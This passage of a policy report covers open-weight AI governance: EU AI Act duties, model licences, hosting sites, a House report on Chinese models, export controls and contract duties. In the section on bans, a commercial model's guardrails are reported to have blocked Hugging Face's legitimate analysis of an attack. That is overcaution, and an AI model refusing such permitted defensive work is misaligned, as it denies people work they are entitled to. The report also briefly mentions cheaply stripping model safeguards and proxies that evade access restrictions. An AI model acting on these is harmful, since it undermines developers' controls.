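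Other parts of the Act don't depend on compute. A recruitment firm that sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so the firm needs to check which date applies. The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of such models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

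Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from writing the technical documentation that other providers prepare for regulators and for companies building on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The exemption saves small developers work, but it can leave the insurer with less information about the model it has inherited.

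### Licences and hosting sites

Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. It disclaims all warranties, so the insurer probably has no claim against Z.AI if the model is faulty.

Other licences restrict what people may do. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite this as an example of how little such terms can achieve. The terms work better against an identifiable company, because the developer can end its licence. Partnership on AI suggests that developers could require people to accept the terms before downloading a model, which would at least give the developer evidence that a particular user had agreed.

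Licences can also serve a commercial purpose. The two House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can normally keep using an older version under the old terms, but it may miss later corrections. A developer that requires these separate agreements can also lose its EU exemption, because the Commission's guidelines don't treat a model as free and open-source if large users need separate permission.

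Partnership on AI gives hosting sites the main responsibility for setting clear moderation rules for the models they host. A site can remove a model, close the account that uploaded it, and refuse variants made for abuse. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A site that size can't realistically test everything it hosts, so it has to depend heavily on complaints.

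Removing a model from a site doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, but a site that required a login could warn those people. The insurer should keep its own copy of the exact version it tested, since a model can disappear from a site for reasons unrelated to its safety.

### The House report on Chinese models

The House committees began investigating in April 2026 and examined three American companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their report of 20 November, the committees concluded that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of this use is hard to track.

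The chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, whose telephone equipment spread through American networks before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a renamed model, unlike equipment on a cell tower, can't be found by physical inspection.

The comparison is weaker on control. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US providers' servers, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. A company that runs a model this way needn't give the developer any way to read its traffic or switch off its copy. The company still depends on the developer for new versions, and its copy may have inherited hidden faults. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave. That is plausible, but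 the same is true of any model whose training the user can't inspect.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the report's 12 recommendations. They include:

- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- setting a standard for establishing where a model came from;
- creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product;
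- testing Chinese models systematically;
- building an American open-weight alternative.

The contract ban is the easiest to enforce, because the government is the customer and can refuse to pay. But a contractor can comply only if it knows what is in its software. Suppose it buys a document-search tool from a supplier that used a model from a second company, which had fine-tuned and renamed Qwen. The contractor would be responsible for using Qwen, even though only the second company knows the model is Qwen. The ban therefore depends on every supplier filling in the bill of materials honestly.

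The same difficulty affects a plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hope to discourage reliance on these models without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September.

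Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money upfront. If he is right, warnings alone won't achieve much. A broad ban would have drawbacks too, because these models can help defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American commercial model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face finished the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2, according to TechNode.

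The bans would also not stop attackers from using Chinese models. The House committees describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model for a few thousand dollars in computing. These dangers are serious, but they would exist even if no American company used a Chinese model, so the case for the bans has to rest on the risks to the companies using the models and to their customers.

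### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. A control works only if someone can refuse access. The developer can do that before publication, but afterwards anyone with a copy of the weights can pass it on.

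Hardware is one remaining way to control who runs a model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up about 744 GB at 8 bits each, more than any single AI processor can hold. Anyone running it has to buy or rent several processors, and a government can restrict chip sales or require cloud companies to check their customers. These controls work less well for small models and for large models that have been compressed.

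The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to hosted models by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The legal basis for treating this access as an export was questionable. The government also hadn't checked whether Anthropic could tell which users were foreign. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

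Users can also evade restrictions on hosted models. The three agencies describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that Chinese companies use to get around geographic restrictions on American models and collect their answers for distillation.

Trade blacklisting is a weaker tool. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies may export to the organisations on it, but Z.AI published GLM-5.2 while on the list. In July Lawfare expected the Trump administration to add more Chinese companies, and reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models. Chinese restrictions could stop the insurer from getting the next GLM, including any corrections, but they wouldn't disable the copy it already has.

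### Duties without the power to fulfil them

If a developer clearly prohibits use of its model in the EU and a European software company builds the model into a product anyway, the software company counts as the model's provider under the European Commission's guidelines. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen and document training it didn't carry out. Its realistic choices are to get the information from the developer or use another model.

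Open-weight developers face a similar problem after release, because they are supposed to watch for serious incidents but can't see how people use the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges this and encourages these developers to focus on building in safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly and telling downstream users about the risks. Developers can carry out these duties, but this approach leaves the monitoring to companies that may not know they are expected to do it.

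Private contracts can create the same mismatch. A supplier might fine-tune GLM-5.2, host it for the insurer and make the insurer "responsible for safe use". If only the supplier can read the logs or switch off the model, the insurer has accepted a duty it can't perform. Before signing, the insurer should check which powers each duty requires. A contract that makes the insurer responsible for stopping misuse should also let it read the logs and switch off the model without the supplier's help. If the contract doesn't, the supplier should keep that duty.
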